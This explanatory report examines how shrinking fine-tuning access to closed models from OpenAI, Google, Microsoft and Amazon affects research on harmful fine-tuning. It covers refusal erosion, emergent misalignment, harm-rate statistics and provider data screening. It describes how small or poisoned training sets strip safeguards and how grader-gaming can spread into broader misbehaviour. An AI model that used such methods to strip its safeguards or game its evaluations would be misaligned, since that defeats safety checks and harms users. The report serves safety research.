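# How limits on fine-tuning closed AI models affect academic research on harmful fine-tuning

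## What fine-tuning changes and what its study requires

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that weakens a language model's safety behavior, whether or not the person doing the training intends it. Researchers study it by testing a model, training it a little more on data they choose, and testing it again. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, this takes hardware and some skill. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders can usually train it only through a fine-tuning API, a service that trains the model on a customer's data and lets the customer use the tuned model without giving them its weights. University and independent researchers who want to run these experiments on closed models therefore depend on the access that developers sell or grant them.

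### How a model learns to refuse, and how it unlearns

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are short pieces of text, often parts of words. In initial training, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a vast body of text. At that stage, the model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. It learns to refuse in post-training, where the developer trains it on example answers and then applies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which favors the kinds of answers that people prefer. Gains in general capability also increasingly come from post-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

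Supervised fine-tuning by a customer uses the same machinery on a smaller dataset of prompts and target answers. For one prompt x with target answer y, the quantity that training pushes down is the loss

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is the token at position t of the target answer, y_<t stands for the answer tokens before it, and p is the probability the model gives to y_t at that point. The sum runs over the answer's tokens. With natural logarithms, a target token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives it probability 0.9, and 4.6 if the model gives it 0.01, so the tokens with the lowest probability have the most influence on training. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) define fine-tuning as finding the change to the safety-trained model's weights that minimizes this loss across the dataset.

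Unless the dataset pairs harmful requests with refusals, L does not increase when the model stops refusing, and training does not penalize a weight change that improves performance on the customer's task but damages safety behavior.

Most services don't adjust every weight. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defenses, describes the usual commercial arrangement, in which the provider aligns the model once, the customer uploads a file, and a light second round of training follows, typically with low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small correction that the model adds to them. The correction requires training few numbers because it is the product of two thin tables. For a square block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of rank 32 trains 262,144, or 1.6%. The provider does not repeat the compute-intensive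 RLHF step afterwards, so it relies on refusals surviving the second round of training.

They often don't, and Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, offer one account of why. They found that safety-trained models refuse in stock phrases: half of the answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave to harmful prompts began with the same few words. When they trained a model to give one fixed refusal to every harmful prompt, it picked the phrase up within about 100 training steps, as fast as it picked up a fixed sentence with no bearing on the prompt. A habit of this kind is easy to install and, on their account, easy to overwrite. In one of their comparisons, a Mistral model trained on fixed refusals gave harmful answers to 24% of test requests, and after further harmless training to 87%. Refusals that explained what was wrong with each request did better, but that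 rate still climbed from 11% to 70%. So the wording of refusals explains part of the fragility and leaves a good deal over. (A related line of work, on shallow alignment, locates the weakness in the first few tokens of an answer.)

### Three different things that can go wrong

Researchers use "harmful fine-tuning" for at least three effects, and a result about one does not automatically carry over to another.

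Some people fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes attackers who place harmful examples in the training data for this purpose, including through hosted fine-tuning services. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that very little data was enough to remove the safeguards of several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. The tuned models also complied with kinds of request that the training data did not contain. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same team, interprets this as a sign that fine-tuning removes a guardrail and exposes behavior that was already there, rather than teaching the model something new.

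Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe by accident. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for a single pass on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers, and the share of harmful test requests whose responses received the most harmful score rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally reduced safety further. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, consider this a critical failure because fine-tuning is now routine and most well-meaning developers are probably unaware that they are deploying a less safe model.

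The third effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, is that training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior broadly, even on unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it by training GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7%. Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals, because a model might still decline to explain bomb-making but give dangerous advice to someone who asked an innocent question.

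Researchers dispute how robust the third effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little corrective training quickly reverses the damage, but most of that recovery vanished once they controlled for answer length. In support of the effect, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no broad misalignment, so the prompts or fine-tuning alone are unlikely to explain the effect. They list several rival explanations (a latent "persona" that training strengthens, the intent that the data imply, properties of the training process itself) and consider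 the cause unresolved because each explanation rests on a different mix of models, data and settings.

### Measuring the damage

The standard measure of the first two effects is the harmful response rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A stated grader, usually another language model, judges whether the model answered.

Suppose a researcher sends 200 harmful test requests to a model and it answers 4. After fine-tuning, the same 200 requests draw 60 answers. The rate has gone from 2.0% to 30.0%. Both figures come from a sample of requests, so each needs a confidence interval. The textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1−p)/n), behaves badly near zero, exactly where a well-behaved model sits before tuning. With 4 answers out of 200 it gives 0.1% to 3.9%, and with no answers at all it shrinks to a point, as if the researcher were certain. Bowyer,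 Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such formulas on simulated evaluations and recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on Wilson for yes-or-no results.

| | Answered | Harmful response rate | 95% Wilson interval |
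|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 4 of 200 | 2.0% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| After tuning | 60 of 200 | 30.0% | 24.1% to 36.7% |

The intervals are far apart, so chance in the choice of requests can't explain the rise. Since both versions receive the same requests, the researcher can also compare the two responses to each request. If the tuned model still answers the original 4, 56 requests have changed from refused to answered and none have changed the other way. That is a rise of 28 percentage points, with an approximate interval of 22 to 34.

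These intervals cover only one source of error, and probably not the largest. The measured rate also depends heavily on the grader's cut-off. Qi and colleagues counted a response as harmful only if the grader gave it 5 on a scale of 1 to 5, while Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues counted everything from 3 upward. If 25 further responses in the example had scored 3 or 4, the first rule would give 30.0% and the second 42.5%, for the same model and the same text. Results also vary between training runs. Fraser and colleagues made seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up and saw surprising variance in the safety results, so one run is weak evidence of a dataset's general effect. A badly tuned model may also write nonsense, which is why Domingues and colleagues score coherence separately and leave incoherent answers out of the rate.

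A credible study needs to compare the same snapshot (a dated, fixed version of the model) before and after tuning. It also needs several training runs, a harmless control dataset and a grader that doesn't change. On a closed model, the provider controls the snapshot and the training runs.

### A ladder of access

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) categorizes the ways a researcher can work with a model, from sending it prompts to modifying its internals. The forms that matter most for fine-tuning research fall into seven levels, ordered by depth of access.

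| Access | What the researcher can do | A question it makes answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Send requests and read the answers | What share of harmful requests does the model answer as sold? |
| Token probabilities | See how likely each next token was | Do refusals lie far outside the model's ordinary way of writing? |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Train on chosen prompts and answers | Does harmless customer data weaken refusals in this model? |
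| Reinforcement fine-tuning | Train against a chosen grader | Does a model that earns reward by gaming its grader misbehave elsewhere? |
| Custom loss | Change what training minimizes | Does a penalty for drifting from the original model preserve refusals? |
| Internal activations | Read, and sometimes alter, the values inside the model as it works | Can its state before tuning predict which answers will go bad afterwards? |
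| Full weights | Copy, inspect, edit and retrain the model freely | Can editing a tuned model's weights undo the damage? |

Any researcher with an account can measure the 4 out of 200 in the first row of the worked example by prompting the model, but measuring the 60 in the second row requires training it.

Token probabilities give indirect evidence of how well safety training will survive fine-tuning. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which shows how improbable a text is under a given model. Safety answers with lower perplexity under the original model generally lasted better through later training. But one variant with low perplexity still gave harmful answers to 76% of requests afterwards, which the researchers could discover only because they were able to train the models.

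Testing explanations of emergent misalignment requires deeper access to a model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations on the test prompts, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that blocking one small set of internal directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding the same directions to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. Editing the weights after fine-tuning did not remove the misalignment. An experiment like this requires access to both the model's activations and its training process, which a service that only accepts a data file cannot offer.

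The levels of access are ordered for convenience, and a provider may offer fine-tuning while hiding token probabilities. Experts have also drawn the boundaries between levels differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classes fine-tuning as white-box access, the deepest technical kind. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which Stephen Casper also co-wrote, puts fine-tuning on custom data one level lower, as grey-box access, and classes only fine-tuning with a custom loss as white-box. The 2024 paper also describes an arrangement in which outsiders can run any process they like on a model but cannot copy its weights, so nearly everything at the top level is possible, at least in principle, without releasing the model.

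### Who does this research

The researchers this report covers work in university groups, at nonprofits, or on their own. The team that ran the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 Turbo is fairly typical. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) lists three PhD students, two professors, a recent Stanford graduate about to become a professor, and a scientist from an IBM laboratory. None of them worked for OpenAI, whose closed model they fine-tuned.

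Researchers at AI companies can get internal access to their employer's models. In a sample of 66 safety papers gathered in April 2023, Bucknall and Trager found that 26 of the 37 papers by company researchers used such access. Of the 18 academic papers, ten used open models, five used an API, two combined approaches and one used internal access. None of the 19 papers on alignment, the area that relied most on fine-tuning, used an API. The sample is old, and it starts from company publications and the papers that cite them, so it probably overstates the companies' share of the field.

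Contracted evaluators, such as Apollo Research, and government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, may test a model before its release under an agreement with the developer, usually to find out whether that particular model has dangerous capabilities. But Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators are often limited to querying the model, and that Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute both had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

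An academic group needs a question it can pursue, and other groups must be able to check the answer later on the same model snapshot. Seven of the twelve researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed, all of them primarily academics, said that access often decided whether a project went ahead. One gave fine-tuning as an example, saying that a project on how a model responds to training does not happen if there is no practical way to train the model.

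## Which closed models can be fine-tuned, by whom, and why access is limited

In December 2026, outside researchers can still fine-tune some closed models, but not the strongest ones. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Google has extended its service to newer models, but not to Gemini 4, its latest generation. Microsoft offers its cloud customers fine-tuning for some older OpenAI models, and Amazon offers it for its Nova models. The only Anthropic model that customers can fine-tune is a Claude model from March 2024, which is available through Amazon.

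### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is ending what it calls self-serve fine-tuning, which a customer can start without a special agreement. On 7 May 2026 it barred organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job from creating new jobs, and on 2 July it did the same for those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027.

The 60-day rule is harder on researchers than on companies. A company with a tuned model in its product runs that model every day, but a university group tends to train several models in a burst, measure them, and leave them idle while it writes the paper. A group that last queried its tuned models in April 2026 could not train another in July if a reviewer asked for one more control.

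Customers who kept their access will have little time to study the last models they train. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. A model trained on 6 January would be available for eight days. After that, nobody could repeat the measurements on it, although OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a shutdown.

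As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* set an earlier shutdown date, 23 October, for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the closed model that Qi and colleagues trained in 2023. The o4-mini model supported reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training favors the higher-scored ones.

When OpenAI retired fine-tuning services in the past, it offered a successor. It announced a new fine-tuning interface in August 2023, before closing its first one in January 2024. In October 2024, it stopped new training on two old models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, and pointed customers to GPT-4o mini, which they could also fine-tune. But for the fine-tuned models due to close in October 2026, it recommended untuned versions of GPT-5.5 and two smaller GPT-5.4 models.

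A few customers have been able to train GPT-5. In May 2026, Microsoft listed reinforcement fine-tuning of the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 as a private preview and warned that a customer's subscription might not include it. OpenAI also has a service called Agent RFT, which trains reasoning models while they use tools. In *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, a talk by OpenAI staff, Zi presents the service through the successes of business customers. There is no known public offer to train GPT-5 or any later OpenAI model. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5 on 11 December 2026.

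### OpenAI's models on Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, Foundry, and sets its own retirement dates there. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on the company's blog, told existing customers that they could keep training those two models after the usual cut-off. Anyone else had until 31 March 2026 to become a fine-tuning customer. The post says that training will end no earlier than "2026-09-31", a date that does not exist and presumably means 30 September. The post gives only an earliest date, so it is unclear whether Foundry still accepts GPT-4o jobs in December. Tuned versions already in use can run until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks longer than at OpenAI.

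The terms for GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, and o4-mini are less restrictive. According to davevoutila, customers can train these models until Microsoft retires the base model, and can use the trained models for a year after that. The post does not limit this to existing customers. A university group with no history at OpenAI might therefore be able to train GPT-4.1 through Foundry, if Microsoft has kept to its February terms and has not yet retired the model. Researchers would need to confirm both points before planning a study that depends on this access.

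### Google's expansion, and where it stops

Google used to offer fine-tuning in two places. The simpler one, the Gemini API for developers, lost its last tunable model in May 2025, when Google retired a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* (2025) said that support would return at some point and directed customers to Vertex AI, the company's enterprise cloud platform, now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

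In December 2025 Google Cloud offered supervised fine-tuning on Vertex AI for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. A customer could submit up to 10 million text examples in a file of up to 1 GB, and every project could run at least one job at a time. Those limits are far above what most safety experiments need. Google also added preference tuning for 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, in which the customer supplies pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and training makes the preferred kind more likely (*Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*). All three 2.5 models were still on sale in November 2026 (Google Cloud, *Google models*).

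Google opened newer models to fine-tuning during 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list limited support for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 20 May and a preview for 3.5 Flash on 22 June. On 19 October, supervised fine-tuning became generally available (Google's term for a finished product rather than a preview) for both models and for 3.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed on 20 November, 79 days after its release. For 3.8 Flash, Google also provides checkpoints, saved versions of the model from partway through training. These would let a researcher see when refusals begin to fail, as well as whether they have failed by the end.

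Access to a preview is less certain. In June 2026, a developer posted *Allowlist request* on Google's forum, reporting that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite worked normally in their project but that only the 2.5 models appeared among those they could tune. The developer asked Google to add the project to an allowlist.

Google Cloud's reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini models is still in preview. Google Cloud introduced it for Gemini 3.5 Flash on 15 June and added support for it in the web console in September, with either Python code or another model as the grader. Customers can write their own reward functions, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, so a researcher could in principle use it to study how learning to game a grader affects a model.

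Google released four Gemini 4 models: Argon on 13 October, Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. As of 23 November, it had not announced fine-tuning for any of them. This may only be a delay, since tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash became generally available five months after the model's release. But in the Gemini 3 generation, Google opened only the smaller Flash and Flash-Lite models to tuning, and the newest Pro model that customers have been able to tune is 2.5 Pro. If Google keeps to that pattern, researchers may be able to fine-tune the faster Gemini 4 models but never Argon or Carbon, which Google presents as its frontier models.

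### Claude and Nova on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock is the cloud service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells models from several developers. In June 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku as the only Claude model that customers could fine-tune, and only in the us-west-2 region. Whether Bedrock still accepts new fine-tuning jobs for the model in December is unconfirmed, so it is best treated as a possible but undependable option. It is also an old model. Its identifier carries the date 7 March 2024, and Anthropic has since released several generations of Claude, including Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

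AWS also listed four of Amazon's own text models: Nova 2 Lite, Nova Micro, Nova Lite and Nova Pro. Customers fine-tune them in the us-east-1 region, and AWS mentions no invitation or waiting list. The list also includes several Llama models, but these are open-weight, so researchers can fine-tune them without Amazon.

The table shows whether each model can be fine-tuned and by whom. OpenAI and Microsoft define "existing customers" differently because each company set its own cut-off.

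| Model and provider | Training method | Who may use it | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions (OpenAI) | Supervised | Existing customers who passed the 60-day test | New jobs: 6 January 2027. Models and tuned versions: 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano (OpenAI) | Supervised | Nobody, if OpenAI kept to its schedule | 23 October 2026 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | Reinforcement | Nobody, if OpenAI kept to its schedule | 23 October 2026 |
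| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (Microsoft Foundry) | Supervised | Customers who joined by 31 March 2026 | Training: end of September 2026 at the earliest. Use: 31 March 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, mini and nano (Microsoft Foundry) | Supervised | Foundry customers, on the February 2026 terms | Training: when the base model retires. Use: one year later |
| o4-mini (Microsoft Foundry) | Reinforcement | Foundry customers, on the February 2026 terms | Training: when the base model retires. Use: one year later |
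| GPT-5 (Microsoft Foundry) | Reinforcement | Selected customers, in private preview as of May 2026 | Not known |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google Cloud) | Supervised | Google Cloud customers | No end to tuning announced |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google Cloud) | Reinforcement | Google Cloud customers, in public preview | No end to tuning announced |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash, Flash-Lite (Google Cloud) | Supervised; also preference tuning for Flash and Flash-Lite | Google Cloud customers, as of December 2025 | Not known |
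| Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen, Neon (Google Cloud) | None announced by 23 November 2026 | Nobody outside Google, as far as is known | Does not apply |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Amazon Bedrock) | Fine-tuning on customer data | AWS customers in one region, as of June 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Nova 2 Lite, Micro, Lite, Pro (Amazon Bedrock) | Fine-tuning on customer data | AWS customers in one region, as of June 2026 | No end to tuning announced |

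Fine-tuning access to all of these models is temporary, even where the provider has not announced an end to tuning. Google Cloud lists retirement dates in 2027 for its current models, most of them marked "or later". Customers cannot carry a tuned model over to a new version of Gemini, so they have to train again.

### What explains the limits

OpenAI gave no reason when it published the timetable for its withdrawal. A customer quoted part of the company's email in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the OpenAI developer forum. In the quoted part, OpenAI says it is "winding down the fine-tuning API and platform" and gives the January date, but no reason. The customer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money.

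Low demand is a plausible reason for OpenAI to end fine-tuning, but the evidence is indirect. OpenAI first cut off organizations that had never used the service and then those that had stopped using it, which is a natural way to wind down a product with few active users. In September 2025, it gave declining usage as a reason for scheduling a group of older models for retirement, but that notice was about the models, not fine-tuning. On 3 June 2026, less than four weeks after the fine-tuning notice, OpenAI also announced the end of its Agent Builder, reusable prompts and evaluation tools, so fine-tuning was one of several developer products it dropped at about the same time.

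Microsoft's experience suggests that a small number of customers can use tuned models heavily. davevoutila reports that hundreds of customers had together put trillions of tokens through tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini models, which Microsoft considered enough to justify an extension. Better base models may also be shrinking the market. Google Cloud advises customers who tuned an older Gemini model to try the newest one untuned first, since they may no longer need a tuned model. Yet Google opened four more models to tuning in 2026, so whatever happened to demand at OpenAI did not deter every provider.

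Cost is hard to separate from demand, because a service with few users spreads its fixed costs over fewer people. To keep tuned models available, a provider also has to keep running the old base models they depend on. Tuned models can also be more expensive to use. According to Google Cloud, a tuned Gemini 3 model uses up a customer's reserved capacity faster than the base model does. Reinforcement fine-tuning adds the expense of generating and grading many answers. Microsoft automatically pauses a job when its training and grading costs reach $5,000, after which the customer can choose to continue without a further cap. These expenses do not show that cost was OpenAI's motive.

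Fear of misuse doesn't explain OpenAI's schedule for ending fine-tuning access well. Providers that restrict a model to prevent misuse usually select customers by identity and purpose. Google Cloud offers the cybersecurity versions of Gemini 4 only to organizations approved for defensive work through its Fairwind Program, and it runs a similar program with Anthropic that lifts some restrictions on Claude for verified organizations. OpenAI's cut-offs depend on past use. A university safety group that had never fine-tuned a model lost the chance to do so on the first day, while an active customer kept access for eight more months with no new check on what it wanted to train.

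On the available evidence, OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning looks commercial. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but did not invoke this exception. The notice also came in October, five months after OpenAI had begun to close fine-tuning. The short notice is unexplained, and it does not show that OpenAI withdrew fine-tuning for safety reasons.

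A provider might also limit fine-tuning to protect its model, though no provider gives this reason in its notices on fine-tuning. This concern better explains why providers keep tuned models on their own servers than why they would close their fine-tuning services. On those servers, a tuned model's weights are no more exposed than in ordinary use, and anyone can already copy a model's behavior by prompting it and collecting the answers. Protecting the model is a stronger reason to refuse deeper access, such as reading internal activations or copying the full weights, which many explanations of emergent misalignment require.

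### Whether closure makes the research unnecessary

If nobody outside OpenAI can fine-tune GPT-6, no customer can remove its safeguards or accidentally weaken them through fine-tuning. A study of how easily this happens in GPT-6 would describe a danger that no longer exists. This argument applies whatever the provider's motive, because ending access for commercial reasons can reduce a risk as much as ending it for safety. It is strongest against studies of a provider's data screening, the automatic check of what customers upload, because finding gaps in the screening protects nobody once the service accepts no data.

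As a general argument, it has a factual problem, because closed models can still be fine-tuned. Google made Gemini 3.8 Flash tunable in the same half-year that OpenAI ended fine-tuning for most of its customers. Some of OpenAI's own models will also remain trainable after January 2027. Under the terms davevoutila announced, Foundry customers can train GPT-4.1 until Microsoft retires it and can use the tuned versions for a year after that. A business that tunes a model this winter could still be running it in 2028, and would have good reason to find out how the training affected the model's refusals.

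Closing access to fine-tuning also affects some customers much more than others. Selected customers could fine-tune GPT-5 in a private preview on Foundry, although this was never open to the public, and OpenAI's phrase "self-serve" does not rule out fine-tuning by agreement. Such customers are easier to vet and unlikely to attack the model on purpose. But vetting does little to prevent accidents, because a reputable company can weaken a model's refusals by training it on a harmless dataset. If only these customers and the developer can fine-tune a model, independent researchers cannot check how often this happens.

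Developers also keep training their own models after the main safety work, sometimes for narrow purposes. Google Cloud describes Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber as a version of Gemini 3.8 Flash with post-training for cybersecurity, and Google built its robotics model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Narrow training of this general kind sometimes produces emergent misalignment in experiments. But a developer, unlike a customer with a fine-tuning API, can repeat its safety training afterwards and test the result with full access, so the risk from any one training run is probably lower. A failure would still reach every user of the model, and only the developer could look for its cause.

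Someone who steals a model's weights can fine-tune them without the developer's service, so closing the fine-tuning API does nothing to reduce the risk from theft. How much protection refusals would still offer after a theft depends on how much data and computing it takes to train them away, which harmful fine-tuning research measures. Theft of a leading model may be unlikely in any given year, and the developer's security is the first defense against it, but if it happens, the research will be useful only if someone has already done it.

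Open-weight models also weaken the argument. Providers cannot withdraw them once people have downloaded the weights, and these models tend to reach the abilities of closed models after a delay. Results from today's closed models could therefore give early warning about the open models of a year or two later. But this point supports research on harmful fine-tuning more clearly than it supports access to closed models, because a skeptic can reply that researchers should study open-weight models instead. That reply holds only to the extent that findings carry over from one kind of model to the other.

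## How access limits affect each step of an experiment

An access limit can stop a study or make its results hard to interpret. Fraser and colleagues had the second problem in a June 2025 study they did at Canada's National Research Council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They fine-tuned two open-weight models and one closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, on the same two harmless datasets. Afterwards, the open-weight models answered more harmful requests than before, while GPT-4o mini appeared to answer fewer.

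### The experiment on open-weight models

The team tested how much a safety measurement shifts when a researcher changes seemingly unimportant details. They trained two small instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two sets of ordinary instructions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly. Both datasets had 14,624 pairs and no safety-related questions. Each training run lasted five epochs, or full passes through the data, and the team saved a checkpoint after each epoch. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which set the chance elements of training.

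They measured safety with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories. A separate model, which the benchmark's developers had trained on human judgments, graded whether each answer fulfilled the request. In earlier tests, its agreement with human annotators was 81% by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

Fine-tuning substantially raised the harmful response rate for both models on both datasets, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, a Llama model tuned for four epochs on Dolly scored from 73% to 82%, depending on the seed. Results also varied between repeated tests of a single tuned model, more than they did for the original. One tuned Llama model, given the same request twice, refused once and produced racist abuse the other time. Temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, affected Llama's results but had no clear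 effect on Mistral's.

As a control, the researchers also replaced the original answers in both datasets with Llama's own answers to the same questions, then trained Llama on those. The harmful response rate stayed far lower than after training on the original answers. This suggests that the content or format of new data causes most of the increase in harmful responses, rather than the mechanics of training. The inference is fairly secure because the researchers chose every training setting themselves and no outside filter altered the answers they measured.

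### Eligibility, upload and data screening

A researcher who wants to repeat the experiment on a closed model first needs an account that can train it. OpenAI no longer gives newcomers this access, even if they want to test a published result they doubt. On Microsoft's cloud, ordinary users may train a model, but only owners may deploy it, which means making it available to answer requests (Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*), so a student who trains a model may have to wait for someone else in their organization to deploy it.

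Next, the researcher uploads the training data as a file with one conversation per line. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning*, so the minimum doesn't rule out small experiments. The researcher has to give the provider the whole dataset before the study is published, and learns little about how the provider will judge the data.

Microsoft automatically screens fine-tuning data for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content, and the job fails if the check finds any above a set severity, according to *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. Customers cannot change the severity thresholds. Microsoft does not charge for a failed job and tells the customer which categories failed, but the sample error message does not identify the examples responsible.

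OpenAI's rejections can be vaguer. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes a message that gives two possible reasons for the rejection. Either the file contains too many examples that violate policy, or it is an attempt to create outputs that violate policy. The customer could not tell which applied. They reported that OpenAI's moderation model had flagged none of the examples and that the same file had worked with GPT-3.5. This is one customer's unverified account, but a researcher who received the same message would not know what had stopped the study either.

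Screening training data is a sensible precaution for the provider and may never interfere with studies that use harmless data such as Alpaca, but it limits what a study of harmful data can find. Suppose a researcher wants to measure the harmful response rate when harmful examples make up 0%, 1%, 10% and 50% of the training data. If the provider accepts only the 0% and 1% files, the results will leave out the conditions in which damage is probably greatest. They might still show fairly well what an ordinary customer could do to the model through that service, but they would reveal much less about how fragile the model's refusals are, so a paper needs to make clear which of these it measured.

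### Training with hidden settings

OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* lists the main settings a customer controls: the training method, the number of epochs, the batch size (how many examples go into each update) and a learning-rate multiplier. The multiplier scales a base learning rate that the page does not give. Fraser and colleagues trained their open-weight models at a learning rate of 0.00002, but could not confirm that OpenAI's service used a comparable one.

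The batch sizes also differed, because the open-weight models used 64 and the interface allowed at most 32 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini therefore went through about twice as many updates per epoch, 457 instead of roughly 229. This probably doesn't explain why it came out safer, since Qi and colleagues had found that smaller batches generally damaged safety more.

The training method is a larger uncertainty. In June 2025 the interface offered "supervised fine-tuning" without specifying the underlying technique. Microsoft says it uses low-rank adapters to tune the OpenAI models on its own cloud, so it is reasonable to guess that OpenAI's service does too. Even if the guess is right, the researcher does not know the adapter's rank or which of the model's layers it changes. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026),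 a follow-up study from the same Canadian institute, treats these as the two key settings and varies both. Customers also cannot supply a custom loss through OpenAI's interface.

A provider could also mix its own safety examples into the customer's data or limit how far training moves the weights, and the customer might see no sign of it. OpenAI returns a finished job's status, seed, settings and results files. Microsoft shows how the loss and the share of correctly predicted tokens change during training. These figures help a researcher judge whether the model learned the dataset, but they do not show how its refusals changed or whether the provider intervened.

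OpenAI also keeps only the checkpoints from the last three epochs. In a five-epoch run, Fraser and colleagues could test GPT-4o mini before training and after epochs three, four and five, but not after one or two. The missing epochs might matter a good deal, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the safety of their open-weight models generally worsened in the first two epochs and then improved, whereas Fraser and colleagues had found that harm rose or stayed level as training continued. Researchers could get the early checkpoints from separate, shorter runs, but would have to pay for them.

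### The provider's safety check

After training, the model must pass another check before the researcher can use it. OpenAI tests the tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. The researcher can see which categories failed. Microsoft runs a similar test using simulated conversations. It records only whether the model is deployable, but its error message names the failed categories.

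Fraser and colleagues saw this check only as a few lines in the job log. The log for one run shows that training took about 42 minutes and the check another 13, after which the model became available. A pass-or-fail check does not change the answers of a model that passes, so it does not explain how fine-tuning could make GPT-4o mini safer.

Blocking some fine-tuned models can bias a study's average results. Suppose five runs on one dataset produce models with true harmful response rates of 5%, 8%, 12%, 25% and 40%, an average of 18%. If the provider blocks the last two models, the researcher can measure only the other three, which average 8.3%. The dataset then looks less than half as damaging as it is. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting how many runs the provider blocked and in which categories, but they still can't measure the blocked models.

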